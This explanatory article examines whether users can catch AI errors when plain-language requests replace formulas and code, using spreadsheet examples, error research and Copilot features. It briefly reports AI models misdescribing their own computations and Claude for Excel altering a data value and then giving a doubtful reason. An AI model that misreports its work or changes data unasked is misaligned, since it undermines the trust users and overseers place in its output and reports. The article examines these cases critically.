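# Can users still catch AI errors when plain-language requests replace formulas and code?

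## What is lost when a question in plain language replaces a formula?

End users are people who compute things for their own jobs but are not professional programmers, such as an accountant with a budget workbook, a ward manager with a staff rota, or a biologist with a table of measurements. Many of them program without calling it programming. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) defines end-user programming as writing a program for one's own use, which includes spreadsheet formulas and small scripts that automate a daily chore. End users usually have little or no training in programming, and research to help them has mostly aimed to make formulas and code easier to learn and write.

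With an AI model, a person can type a request in ordinary language and get a number, a table or a finished workbook without writing a formula. This saves labor, but whether users can still catch the model's errors depends first on what they can inspect afterwards. A formula stays in its cell, where anyone with the file can read it, rerun it and correct it. An answer in a chat window may have been produced without any formula or code, or with code that the person never sees or cannot read.

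### Formulas, queries and scripts

Take a small firm whose manager wants net sales in the North region for July to September 2026, "net" meaning after refunds. The orders sit in a spreadsheet:

| Row | A: Region | B: Date | C: Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | North | 3 July | 1,200 |
| 3 | South | 9 July | 800 |
| 4 | North | 12 August | −300 (refund) |
| 5 | North | 15 August | 950 |
| 6 | North-East | 20 August | 400 |
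| 7 | North | 30 September | 700 |

The right answer is 1,200 − 300 + 950 + 700 = 2,550.

A formula is an instruction in a spreadsheet cell. The cell displays the result and keeps the instruction underneath. Excel's function for this job is SUMIFS, which adds the numbers in one range that meet conditions on other ranges. According to Microsoft's *SUMIFS function*, the official reference page, the range to add comes first, followed by pairs of a range to test and the condition to test it against. The manager's formula is therefore:

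```
=SUMIFS(C2:C7, A2:A7, "North",
        B2:B7, ">="&DATE(2026,7,1), B2:B7, "<"&DATE(2026,10,1))
```

It adds the amounts in column C for every row whose region is North and whose date falls on or after 1 July and before 1 October.

A query puts the same question to a database, usually in the language SQL:

```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE region = 'North'
  AND order_date >= '2026-07-01' AND order_date < '2026-10-01';
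```

A script is a longer list of instructions in a general programming language such as Python. It might open the file, discard duplicate rows and convert currencies before adding anything up.

Each of these is an intermediate artifact, something between a request and its result that a person can inspect. A working table counts too, such as a filtered list of the four North orders with a total beneath. *More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for displays of an AI system's analytical choices that designers create for people to review and steer. The wider sense fits better here because a formula that nobody designed for review can still expose a fault.

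A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no built-in SUMIFS function. It learned from a vast body of text to produce text piece by piece. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft Research paper on checking AI output, distinguishes two ways a model can respond to a request. It may produce the answer directly, so that "2,550" is just the next piece of text, or it may use other software, for example by writing a query or script that an ordinary program runs. In the second case, an exact record of the method exists, whether or not the manager sees it.

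### What people do with a visible method

The most basic use of a formula is to show how someone got a number. Sarkar notes that a spreadsheet user who sees SUM behind a total trusts the addition, because SUM is a fixed procedure that a known company wrote and checked. The same is true of SUMIFS, so a manager doesn't need to redo the arithmetic and can focus on checking that the formula uses the right region and dates.

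A formula also helps people locate the error when a total looks wrong. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply once public debt passes 90 percent of GDP, and governments cited the finding to justify austerity. Other researchers later obtained the spreadsheet and found that an averaging formula left out five countries, which the published averages alone would probably not have revealed. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026), a study of 121 publicly reported spreadsheet incidents, includes the case and notes that critics also disputed other parts of the method.

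A formula can also be reused. Suppose a late North order for 500, dated 29 September, arrives in row 8. The manager extends the ranges by one row and gets 3,050. If she forgets, the cell still displays 2,550, but she can see from "C2:C7" in the formula that row 8 is left out. She can get the figure for the South by changing one word, and the figure for the next quarter by changing two dates.

A hard-coded value, meaning a fixed number in a cell where a formula should compute it, rules all of this out. It may be correct when it is entered. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) treats numbers typed into formulas as errors that do no harm at first but make later errors more likely. It cites an experiment by Teo and Tan in which students who had typed fixed numbers into their formulas made more mistakes when they later had to change an assumption. An answer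 that a user copies from a chat window into a workbook is also a hard-coded value.

When a method is visible, new staff can also understand at least part of it. Whoever takes over the manager's workbook can see that "North" excludes North-East without asking her.

Losing the formula or script matters less when nobody was going to keep it. Sarkar observes that much end-user programming is throwaway work, such as a script that cleans one file once, and that end users often accept programs they know to be flawed when the flaws don't matter for the task. Users who get a direct answer from a model for such jobs still have to find out whether it is right, though, and Sarkar adds that when a one-off job occasionally becomes a regular one, they have to replace the opaque transformation with a repeatable script.

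### Four totals and one sentence

Here is a version of the manager's formula with a common fault:

```
=SUMIFS(C2:C7, A2:A7, "North",
        B2:B7, ">="&DATE(2026,7,1), B2:B7, "<"&DATE(2026,9,30))
```

It returns 1,850. The last condition admits only dates before 30 September, so the order for 700 on that day drops out. A reader can see the fault in the final pair of arguments, where the "less than" sign sits next to the last day of the quarter. Another version drops the refund:

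```
=SUMIFS(C2:C7, C2:C7, ">0", A2:A7, "North",
        B2:B7, ">="&DATE(2026,7,1), B2:B7, "<"&DATE(2026,10,1))
```

This gives 2,850 because the extra condition `">0"` keeps only positive amounts. An asterisk can also make the total wrong. Microsoft's page explains that it stands for any sequence of characters, so a formula with `"North*"` in place of `"North"` also includes the North-East order and returns 2,950.

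Even a careful reader will miss some faults in a query without knowing what a column contains. A database user might write the date condition as `BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'`, which is correct if the column stores plain dates. If the column also stores the time of day, the range ends at 00:00 on 30 September, and the query misses an order from that afternoon. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Don't Do This*, a list of common mistakes with that database program, warns against using `BETWEEN` with timestamps. It recommends two separate conditions, one for dates on or after the start and one for dates before the end limit, as in the correct query above.

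These totals are silent errors, plausible results that trigger no warning. Excel shows an error for a misspelled function name but accepts a wrong date.

Now suppose the manager asks a model instead, and it replies with a number and the sentence "I added up third-quarter sales in the North." That sentence fits 2,550, but it also fits 1,850, because it doesn't specify whether the quarter includes its last day, and 2,850, because "sales" can mean sales before refunds. A generous reader could make it fit 2,950. The manager can check six orders by hand, but with sixty thousand she has only the sentence, which is compatible with all of these mistakes.

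A fuller sentence, such as "I added every order marked North, refunds included, from 1 July through 30 September", would rule out all of the wrong totals, provided that it is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation actually carried out. There is reason to doubt this when a model produces a number directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how its early lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrongly described the school method of carrying the one. On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, it reported a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of, although their method captures only a fraction of what goes on inside the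 model.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) offers a general reason for such mismatches. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. The explanations can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on a similar case. They asked 18 models questions such as "does this patient have heart disease?" and then changed a detail or two, such as the patient's age. Other AI models had to guess the new answer, with and without seeing the first explanation. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, seeing the explanation closed 11 to 37 percent of the gap between the guessers' accuracy without it and a perfect score. But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled every guesser. The study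 used yes-or-no questions and AI guessers, so the figures do not apply to a manager checking a sales total.

The same test works well here. From the formula, a manager can tell whether a further North refund of 100 in August would lower the total, without having to trust anyone's account of the calculation. This is unclear from the statement "I added up third-quarter sales in the North", which leaves out whether refunds were subtracted.

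Users may need expertise to doubt an AI's explanation of its own error. In *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, Grossman and Hsu (2026) gave a business-school case to Claude for Excel, an assistant that works inside the spreadsheet, and found that it had changed one of the data values. This altered the result only in the sixth significant digit. When asked why, Claude said it had made the change to improve the numerical stability of its algorithm. Grossman, who has expertise in optimization, did not believe this, though he and Hsu could not prove it false without a separate research project. They remark that someone without that background might have accepted the explanation and thought they had learned something. They also already had a model of the same case that they trusted and could compare with Claude's, which most users lack.

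### No artifact, hidden artifact, unread artifact

What the manager has lost depends on how the model produced the number and what the product displays.

With *no artifact*, the model answers directly, so the user has no formula or code to check. The user can ask for an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model got its answer. To check the result, the user can ask for a formula instead of a number or recompute the figure independently.

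A *hidden artifact* is code that ran but that the user does not see. Product designers can fix this by showing the code, as happened with Excel's Flash Fill, which infers a text manipulation from a few examples. Sarkar recounts that Flash Fill did not display the programs it generated at first, and that a later version showed its formulas in some cases so that users could check and debug them.

Disclosure does little to help with an *unread artifact*, meaning code that is on the screen but that the user does not or cannot read. Sivaraman and colleagues illustrate this with an invented clinician, Art, who asks an AI system why some cancer patients respond poorly to treatment. He gets a predictive model with excellent results and hundreds of lines of code. Art cannot tell whether the results reflect a real effect or whether the system solved a subtly different problem, and he spends weeks with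 data science experts to find out. He needs a version of the method that he can read, a colleague who can read the existing one, or a check that doesn't require reading the code, such as running the method on a few cases whose answers he knows.

Real analysts differ in similar ways. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), Gu and colleagues watched 22 of them check AI-produced analyses. Those comfortable with code went straight to it. Others preferred explanations in words, or went back to the original data when they could not tell where an intermediate result had come from.

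Users may leave formulas or code unread even when they have the skill to read them. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a spreadsheet hides its logic behind a grid of values even when every formula is present. The researchers gave an AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps by itself, to eight people, most of them experienced spreadsheet users. Participants knew they could click on a cell to see its formula, but doing so across a large range was impractical. A lesson in Excel would not have solved this problem, but a summary of the formulas and ranges involved would have helped.

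### Which errors an artifact can reveal

Gordon and colleagues count any part of a response that does not match the user's intent as a mistake. The definition has to be broad because a correct answer to a question the user did not ask is still a model error. The usual classification of errors inside a spreadsheet, from Panko and Halverson, separates mechanical slips, logic errors and omissions. Plain-language requests need a fourth category for misread requests.

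Slips are errors of execution, such as a mistyped number or a reference to the wrong cell. In 1995 an accountant at a Fidelity fund left the minus sign off a loss of $1.3 billion, which made the estimated dividend distribution wrong by about $2.6 billion. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced a loss of about $92 million caused by a single wrong date. Thorne and Collins treat both as the same kind of error. A reader can see a slip in a formula, but a slip in the data is harder to catch because the formula that uses the mistyped amount is correct, and only a comparison with the source document will reveal the mistake.

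A logic error is a wrong formula that its author meant to write. In 2012, a risk model at JPMorgan divided by a sum instead of an average, and so understated the bank's risk. Anyone who opens such a formula can see the division, but will recognize the error only if they know what should be there. Slips and logic errors can be hard to tell apart. In one of Panko's experiments, some participants added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them, and the two researchers at first disagreed about which kind of error it was. The date in the 1,850 formula is just as ambiguous. The distinction hardly matters to someone checking the result, because the formula looks the same either way.

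Panko, however, thinks a person who looks only at the spreadsheet is unlikely to notice omissions. He defines them as things that belong in the model but are missing, often because someone misunderstood the situation. They made up 21 percent of the errors in a set of income statements that 82 people built for one of his studies. Suppose the firm in the North example also sells through an online marketplace and keeps those orders in a separate file. The SUMIFS formula would still be correct, but its result of 2,550 would be wrong because it leaves out those orders. The five countries missing from the Reinhart and Rogoff calculation were easier to find because their data was in the file, next to a range that stopped short. In 2026 the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, ran about 37 meters short because the spreadsheet of starting positions lacked a correction that experienced staff had always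 made from memory. According to Thorne and Collins, those staff had left, and nothing in the file showed that the correction was missing.

Sometimes the code shows that the model misread a request. Sarkar reproduces an example from 2023 in which a user asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the model wrote code that counted the rows with New Orleans in the "Host City" column. The result is a believable small number, but anyone who reads the column name will see the mistake. In other cases the formula contains no visible error. The one that returns 2,850 is correct for a manager who wants sales before refunds.

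Grossman and Hsu describe this with a distinction from software engineering. Verification checks whether the spreadsheet correctly implements the model, while validation checks whether it is the right model for the business situation, and an ambiguous request may have several right models. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) divides the user's task into confirming that the system interpreted the question correctly, that it chose the right data, and that the operations on those data were sound. A formula is good evidence of whether the operations were sound. It shows which range was used but not what data lie outside it, and it helps a reader check the interpretation only if she compares it with what she meant. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) reaches a similar point using a checklist for good spreadsheet models. Excel's option to display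 all formulas makes it trivial to confirm that every input has its own cell, that results come from formulas, that those formulas contain no fixed numbers, and that labels are present, but the remaining item, accuracy, is hard to confirm.

Knowledge of the subject can make up for some of this, if experts can inspect the system's work in terms they understand. Sivaraman and colleagues describe a project to predict brain injury from emergency doctors' notes, in which an AI system listed the concepts it relied on in ordinary medical language. The team saw that the model relied heavily on "brain bleed", which is known only after the diagnostic test whose use the model was supposed to guide. The system had therefore been solving an easier problem than the one intended, a fault that could have been there even if every step had run exactly as written.

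Gordon and colleagues add that the repair depends on what went wrong. The user can fix the output if the model did the right task badly, but she has to reword the request if the model misinterpreted it. The researchers also note that the user's intent may need to change. For example, a manager may notice `">0"` in a formula and only then realize that she had never decided whether refunds should count.

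## What record do today's tools leave of a calculation?

By late 2026, the same request can leave a formula, a script that nobody sees, or no method at all, depending on the product and sometimes on a setting inside it. The main kinds of tool leave the following behind when a user asks for a figure such as the North sales total:

| Kind of tool | Does a formula or code exist? | Does the user see it by default? | Can the user rerun it? |
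|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer without code | No | There is nothing to see | No; asking again may bring a different answer |
| Chatbot that runs code | Yes, a script | Varies by product; the code may sit behind a click | Yes, with the script and the data file |
| Agent that edits a workbook | Usually formulas, though an agent can also type in fixed numbers | Cells show results; the formula appears when the user selects a cell | Formulas recalculate by themselves |
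| Plain-language question to a database | Yes, a query | Varies by product | Yes, with the query and access to the data |

When a chat assistant answers without code, the only record is the conversation, sometimes with citations. Microsoft announced in July 2026 that Copilot, its AI assistant, would link its answers to the exact content behind them (Releasebot, *Excel Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). These links help users check which figures an answer drew on, but not how Copilot combined them.

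Chatbots that run code create an exact record of the calculation. ChatGPT, for example, has been able to write and run Python on an uploaded file since 2023. But a user needs both the script and the file it read to repeat the calculation elsewhere, and someone who copies only the answer into a report keeps neither. A chatbot may also use a script for one question and answer the next without running any code, and the two replies can look alike.

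A database accepts only queries, so a tool has to turn a plain-language question into one. Some products give the user that query. The "get data" skill that Microsoft added to Excel for the web in October 2026 fetches and reshapes data through Power Query, Excel's import tool, and leaves a query that the user can inspect, edit and refresh. Since July, users have also been able to attach a report from Power BI, Microsoft's business reporting program, and ask Copilot to analyze the data behind it. Copilot applies the rules that limit each person to certain rows, so a colleague with different permissions could ask the same question about the same report and get a different total.

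Products from other companies also vary in the record they leave. In *New tech features for Mar-May 2026*, a digest for accountants, Benaim (2026) recommends Smart Fill in Google Sheets for researching many items at once or producing a formula from a prompt. Users can inspect the formula like any other, but the researched text has no calculation behind it. Benaim also mentions Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can change files and folders on the user's computer. The record it leaves depends partly on the file type, since a workbook can hold formulas, but a table saved as plain text normally holds only values.

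### What Excel records of Copilot's edits

Copilot in Excel has three modes. It opens in edit mode, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, and changes the workbook directly using Excel's own formulas, charts and PivotTables (tables that summarize rows of data). A manager who asks for a total in this mode can usually expect a cell with a formula. In chat mode, the answer stays in a side pane and the workbook doesn't change. Microsoft's list of common questions about Copilot lists chat as the only mode on Android phones, so the same request may leave a formula on a laptop but only a reply on a phone.

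According to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026), Copilot's plan mode outlines the steps and the data it may use before making any edits. The user can change this outline, which makes it possible to correct a misread request early, for example if the plan leaves out refunds. But the formula Copilot later writes could still contain an error the plan didn't show, such as the wrong date.

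While Copilot edits, Excel highlights the changed cells and puts a green marker on the tabs of changed sheets. These signs disappear when Copilot finishes, and the user then has to look in Show Changes, a pane that lists who changed a cell, when, and what it contained before. The pane covers the past 365 days, according to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*. In May 2026 Microsoft added a small flag and a Copilot icon to the pane's entries in Excel for the web if a collaborator made the change with Copilot. In November it began to group Copilot's edits into summary cards for some Windows users who test early versions, because checking many edits one at a time is slow.

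Show Changes has gaps that particularly affect AI edits. Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* says the pane covers cell values and formulas but not charts, formatting, filters or changes to PivotTables. Copilot often works through PivotTables, and in November Microsoft gave testers a version that can group PivotTable data by date or custom groups on request. If Copilot puts a month in the wrong group, the pane won't show it, and the user will have to find the error in the PivotTable.

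The pane may also lack a cell's previous value if an add-in made the change, which could affect third-party AI add-ins. Saving a copy of the file or editing it in an old version of Excel can empty the pane, and a user of Excel for the web can clear it deliberately. Users then have to rely on Version History, which keeps earlier states of the whole file.

Since August 2026, users have been able to ask Copilot about a workbook's change history. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* suggests questions such as who changed the values on a forecast sheet, or what Copilot has changed in the workbook. Copilot can also undo particular edits or restore earlier formulas. This makes a long history easier to search, but Copilot only reports changes that Excel has tracked, so it has the same gaps as the Show Changes pane. Its answer is also another model-written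 account, and the page tells users who want to inspect the underlying history to open Show Changes.

Since April, Copilot has been able to run Python while it edits, either at the user's request or when Copilot selects it for the task. Microsoft's announcement lists transformed data and charts as the results but doesn't say that the code stays in the workbook. A separate Python skill, which testers received in August, leaves Python formulas that the user can edit and refresh. A user who wants to check an analysis may therefore do better to ask for the Python formula than for the chart.

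As Microsoft describes them, Show Changes entries do not include the request that led to an edit. Since August, Copilot has kept a list of past conversations for users with a commercial license, but the list contains only the user's own chats. A colleague who inherits the workbook can read a formula and see that Copilot wrote it, but would have to ask the previous owner what she had requested.

### COPILOT(), the prompt in the cell

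For about a year, Microsoft tested a feature that did the reverse, keeping the request in the workbook but no method. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (August 2025)* (2025) introduced COPILOT(), a function that sent a prompt to an AI model and displayed the reply in the grid. Its syntax was:

```
=COPILOT(prompt_part1, [context1], [prompt_part2], [context2], ...)
```

The prompt parts were text and the contexts were cells or ranges. Excel joined them in order into a single message. With customer comments in B2 to B100, for instance, a user could write:

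```
=COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100)
```

The model would return a label for each comment and fill the cells below. ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel* reported that users could also put the function inside ordinary ones such as IF, so the model's reply could determine what the rest of the formula did.

This left more of a record than a chat answer does. Anyone who opened the file could click on the cell and read the question. They could also see which data the model had, because at first the function had no access to the rest of the workbook, other files or the internet. A reader who saw B2:B100 would know the model had not received a comment in row 101. In May 2026 Microsoft let the function search the web. A later version of Microsoft's support page, *COPILOT Function*, said references to the web sources were "coming soon". Without them, the cell no longer showed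 everything the model might have used to produce the answer.

With Excel's COPILOT function, the cell does not show how the model got from the data to the answer. *Introducing Excel's new COPILOT function*, published by ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes a request for the states of Australia. The reply included the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory, which are not states. The request was fine, so rereading it would not have revealed the mistake. A user would have had to know the answer or look it up.

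On its support page, Microsoft advised against using the function for calculation. It recommended the function for summarizing text, sorting comments into categories and making up sample data. It told users to choose native formulas such as SUM and AVERAGE for numerical work that required "accuracy or reproducibility", and XLOOKUP, an ordinary Excel function, for finding a value in a table. It also warned against using the function for financial reports and legal documents.

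Results were hard to reproduce because the function could return a different one each time Excel recalculated it, even with the same prompt and data. According to the page in April 2026, the function used the April 2025 version of gpt-4.1-mini, and Microsoft would replace that model over time, which might change results. If the function was inside an IF formula, a different reply could change other results in the workbook.

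Users who wanted a stable result could copy the cell and paste it back as a value, as the page suggested, but this replaces the prompt with a hard-coded value. A careful user could keep a copy of the prompt in a neighboring cell, but nothing would connect the two if someone later edited either one.

COPILOT() never reached general release. Microsoft's public roadmap entry *RM499658* (2025) listed the release for December 2026, while TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* gives January 2027. On 13 August 2026, Microsoft told administrators in *MC1454373* (2026) that it would withdraw the function on 14 September. It explained that the change "helps streamline the Copilot experience within Excel" and directed users to the side pane for the same kinds of task.

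The notice said that the function would no longer be available and that users could not create new formulas with it, but it did not say what would happen to formulas already in workbooks. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) advised readers to assume that those formulas would break and to convert the results to fixed values before the deadline. It also disputed that the side pane was a replacement, because a formula stays in the workbook where others can see it, while a chat answer has to be read, judged and pasted in by a person. The criticism is fair about the request, which COPILOT() kept visible in the workbook. For numbers, however, a native formula that Copilot writes from the side pane is a better record than COPILOT() was, because it shows the calculation.

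### Dijkstra's case for formal notation

A carefully written request could perhaps serve as the record, though the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought ordinary language unsuited to the job. In the late 1970s, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued against the idea that computers would become easier to use once people could instruct them in their native language.

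Dijkstra's argument starts from the history of programming. The earliest programmers wrote machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. This code had almost no redundancy, so a slip of the pen usually produced another valid instruction, which the machine ran, giving a wrong answer. Later languages had more structure, so many slips broke a rule and caused an error message. Dijkstra considered this a significant improvement.

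He argued more generally that a formal text has to obey a few simple rules, which exclude a great deal of the nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. What we call the naturalness of our own language, he wrote, comes down to how easily we can make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He blamed the stagnation of Greek mathematics on its reliance on words and pictures, and credited later progress to the symbols of Descartes, Leibniz and others. He also argued that giving the machine more of the work doesn't necessarily leave less for the person, because communication between the two is also work, and a badly chosen way of communicating can make more work for both.

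Sarkar reproduces an example from earlier research in which a user asked for all rows where a column called gamma was less than 40 "and" all rows where it was more than 53. A colleague would understand that the user wanted both groups of rows. But the query `gamma < 40 AND gamma > 53` finds nothing, because no number meets both conditions. The user needs `OR`. Someone writing the query has to choose between the two operators, which the English request doesn't require. The model in the example wrote code that kept only the rows below 40, an omission that a user could see in the code but not in the request.

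Formal rules don't exclude every kind of nonsense. Dijkstra acknowledged this, describing the computer as a faithful slave that would carry out foolish instructions as long as they were well formed. A database will run the contradictory query above without reporting an error. But the query has a definite meaning, which matters more than error messages to someone checking a result.

Dijkstra ended by guessing that machines programmed in our native tongues would be as hard to build as to use. Many people now use such machines, but many of these tools still use formal notation. When a model translates a sentence into SUMIFS or SQL, the user can still read the formula or query that produces the result. Dijkstra's objection applies most directly to tools that skip this translation, as COPILOT() did.

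### Sarkar on whether end users will still need code

In a 2023 essay, Sarkar asks whether end users will have any reason to deal with code once a model can write it for them, and considers whether each of eight possible reasons is likely to last.

The most obvious is that models make mistakes. In one of the essay's examples, a programmer asked for the average length of all strings in a list that contained a given string. For the list "cat", "cart" and "dog" and the string "ca", the answer should be 3.5, the average of 3 and 4. The model's code instead multiplied the length of "ca" by the share of strings that contained it, which gives about 1.3. Sarkar expected models to improve on such crude errors, but predicted that people would then ask for harder things, much as traffic grows to fill a widened road. Sarkar also doubted that code would help much in those cases, since end users already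 find it difficult.

Code also lets people specify both what they want and how to compute it, for example without looking up private data that the task does not need. Sarkar thinks more structured prompts could provide some of this control. Writing a program may also make people feel more capable, and some may recognize that a chore can be automated only because they know what formulas can do. Sarkar also sees possible substitutes for these benefits, such as a model that suggests automations.

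Sarkar regards code as a predictable way to explain and debug a calculation, but a hard one for end users, who may be better served by other methods. The essay's firmest point in favor of code is that users trust well-tested functions such as SUM, an advantage Sarkar doesn't expect better models alone to remove. Sarkar suggests that future systems might restrict their explanations to verified procedures, which would amount to a readable record that isn't code.

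The last reason is that prompting may be less informal than it seems. People who want reliable results learn to phrase their prompts carefully, and some professional programmers regard this as programming at a higher level. Sarkar also considers the possibility that the language people use with models will develop as legal and scientific language did, becoming precise where a community needs it to be. The essay leaves open what will happen to code. But if prompts do become as exact as contracts, end users will have a new kind of technical text to read, and it may be as hard to check as contracts often are.

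### People have always delegated calculations in words

An obvious reply to Dijkstra is that managers asked clerks and analysts for figures in ordinary sentences long before computers existed. They could be vague because the other person filled in what they left out. An analyst who knows the firm knows whether "sales" means sales after refunds, or asks if she is unsure. Much of the nonsense that ordinary language lets through is harmless when the listener can filter it out, and current models can do some of this filtering too.

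Explanations in words alone are less dependable than this suggests. Littman's *Will AI Render Programming Obsolete?* describes a pilot study with pairs of people recruited online. The researchers explained a version of an averaging problem to one member of each pair and tested that person's understanding. Those who understood the problem explained it to their partners in their own words, and only about half of the partners could then solve it. The study was small, and the participants were strangers without the shared background of an analyst and a manager, so it probably understates how well delegation works in an office. Littman also notes that novice programmers fail more than half the time when they have to specify an average in code, so asking end users to write everything themselves would not have solved the problem.

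Delegation in an office also leaves more than the request. The analyst returns a workbook that the manager or a successor can open. If a figure looks odd next month, the analyst may remember that she excluded one large order and why. The history of delegation is therefore a good argument for letting people ask in words, but a weak one for keeping those words as the only record. The user of a direct chat answer is in much the same position as a manager who received only a number from her analyst and had nobody to ask about it.

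### What a saved prompt leaves open

A user who has no formula can still save the prompt, which is better than saving only the number because it records the question, something a formula may not make clear. But a prompt does not determine the calculation, because its wording can be ambiguous and the system can respond to the same prompt in different ways.

The question "What was our average order last quarter?" can be read in several ways. The average could be the mean or the median. A refund might count as an order, reduce the value of an earlier one or be left out. "Last quarter" means different months depending on when someone reads the question, and the firm's financial year may not start in January. The user can specify all of this in the prompt if she thinks of it. Writing an Excel formula makes her settle at least some of these points, because she has to choose a function and specific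 cells. A prompt works without those choices, so the model makes any that she leaves out.

Even an exact prompt may go to a different model the next time. Releasebot's copies of the monthly posts show that the models offered in Copilot in Excel changed between April and November 2026 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to GPT-6.2 Sol, with others available to some customers. Users with the right subscription can choose a model or let Copilot pick one. According to Microsoft, the choice lasts only for the session, and Copilot returns to the default when Excel closes. To repeat an old request, a user would therefore need a note of which model answered it, and Microsoft would still have to offer that model. A newer model may well give a better answer, but the user would then have two figures and no way to tell from the prompt why they differ.

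Results can also vary when the prompt and the model stay the same. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. A one-word difference early on can lead to a different reading of the request or a different method. Sarkar warned in 2023 that models could give widely different responses to the same query, and Microsoft, in its note about recalculation, told users of COPILOT() to expect differing results. If two runs disagree, the user learns that something needs checking, but agreement is weaker evidence that the result is right, because a model can misread a request the same way each time.

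This variation matters less when the user asks for a formula. The model may write a different one on another day, but the one in her workbook will keep doing the same calculation until someone edits it. Saved requests lack this stability. In October 2026 Microsoft let Copilot users turn a recurring task into a reusable skill by describing or demonstrating the steps. The instructions stay the same, but a model has to interpret them again each time. A user who relies on such a skill for a monthly total should have it fill in a formula she has already checked, so that the model handles only the steps around the calculation.

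## How many errors did people find when the formulas were in view?

The manager can check a formula and still miss errors in it. Researchers measured how well people check spreadsheets long before anyone could ask an AI model for a budget. A person working alone who knows that the spreadsheet may contain errors typically finds slightly more than half of them. AI tools should be compared with this rate rather than with a user who catches every error, because the experiments found no such user.

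### How often people make errors and find them

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, brings together three sets of results. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets for a variety of tasks. Their cell error rate, the share of formula cells that are wrong, was 3.9 percent on average. Researchers normally count only the cell where a mistake begins, not later cells that are wrong because they depend on it.

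The second set covers 85 spreadsheets that organizations actually used. Inspectors, mostly from commercial auditing firms, spent several days on each and found errors in 94 percent of them. The third set covers nine experiments, with over 1,000 participants in total, that measured the detection rate, the share of existing errors that a checker finds. The average was 60 percent.

These rates resemble those for other mental work. Panko cites four large collections of software inspections, in which programmers had made between 1.9 and 3.7 errors per hundred lines of code. Proofreaders catch about 81 percent of simple spelling errors and 66 percent of more complex ones. Panko (2016) reports that a programmer checking code alone finds only 20 to 40 percent of the errors, though Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, gave 40 to 60 percent. In every case people are much better at writing something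 correctly than at finding their own or others' errors, so the spreadsheet itself is probably not the main problem.

People catch more errors when they inspect a spreadsheet in teams. In an experiment that Panko published in 1999, individuals caught 63 percent of the errors in a spreadsheet, while teams of three caught 83 percent. The gains were largest for the errors that were hardest to find. Software companies have long inspected code in teams, and they limit each session to about an hour because people miss more errors as they tire. An end user preparing a budget, however, usually checks it alone.

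### Which errors people miss

The average of 60 percent hides large differences between errors. In 2004 Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people to look for them. They had used spreadsheets for almost seven years on average. He also ran 11 auditing programs on the same spreadsheet. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, reproduce his results, including these:

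| Planted error | Found by people | Found by software |
|---|---|---|
| A formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| A sum includes extra cells | 57% | 9% |
| Operations happen in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| "25" typed in place of the cell reference C25 | 55% | 36% |
| A range is incomplete | 52% | 55% |
| A formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| A formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
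| A number in the data has a typing error | 32% | 0% |
| A formula adds values that it should not add | 17% | 0% |
| A number is stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| A lookup formula is wrong | 6% | 9% |
| A date formula has a year-2000 fault | 2% | 36% |

Across all 15 errors, people found 37 percent on average and the programs found 27 percent. Nobody found every error. Some of the missed errors are almost invisible to a reader. For example, a number that Excel stores as text looks like any other number, but SUM skips it. Software can test for this automatically, which explains why the programs did so well on it.

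Planted errors may differ from accidental ones, because people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are easy to define and may overlook whole types that occur naturally. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used 44 spreadsheets that business students had built for an earlier study, each containing a two-year income forecast for a maker of slow cookers. The students had accidentally made 97 errors. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet, without knowing whether it contained any errors, and together they found 54 of the 97, or 56 percent. This is close to the results with planted errors, so planting does not seem to have distorted the detection rates for people much.

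Auditing software did much worse on natural errors than on planted ones. In an earlier test with 17 planted errors, the best auditing program scored 84 percent. Aurigemma and Panko tried Excel's own error checker and a commercial program, Spreadsheet Professional, on the 97 natural errors. Five students, who already knew where the errors were, ran both programs and judged whether each warning would have helped someone find an error. The programs usefully flagged an error in 5 of 970 chances.

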